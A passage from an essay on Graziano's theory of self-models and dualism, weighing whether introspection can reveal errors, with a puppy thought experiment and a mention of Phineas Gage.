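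Graziano imagines a stranger case, in which someone alters a girl's brain so that she perceives herself as a puppy, remembers being one and feels certain that she is one. She cannot discover the error by looking inward. But if a friend points out that puppies do not understand English, she may work out that something is wrong, even though she still feels like a puppy.

Checks of this kind assume that some perceptions and some reasoning are good enough to start from. Dualists also assume this whenever they argue, so the assumption gives them no advantage. People have mostly checked the feeling of being separate from the body by consulting the same feeling again, which is not an independent check.

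The critic is right, though, that knowing brains simplify does not tell scientists whether the self-model is wrong to represent the self as non-physical. Scientists can compare Bob's account of his arm with the arm, and people's reports of what they are attending to with measurements of attention, but they have no instrument that directly tests whether the self is non-physical. To settle that, they need evidence about how minds depend on brains, such as the case of Phineas Gage, rather than an explanation of how people came to believe otherwise.
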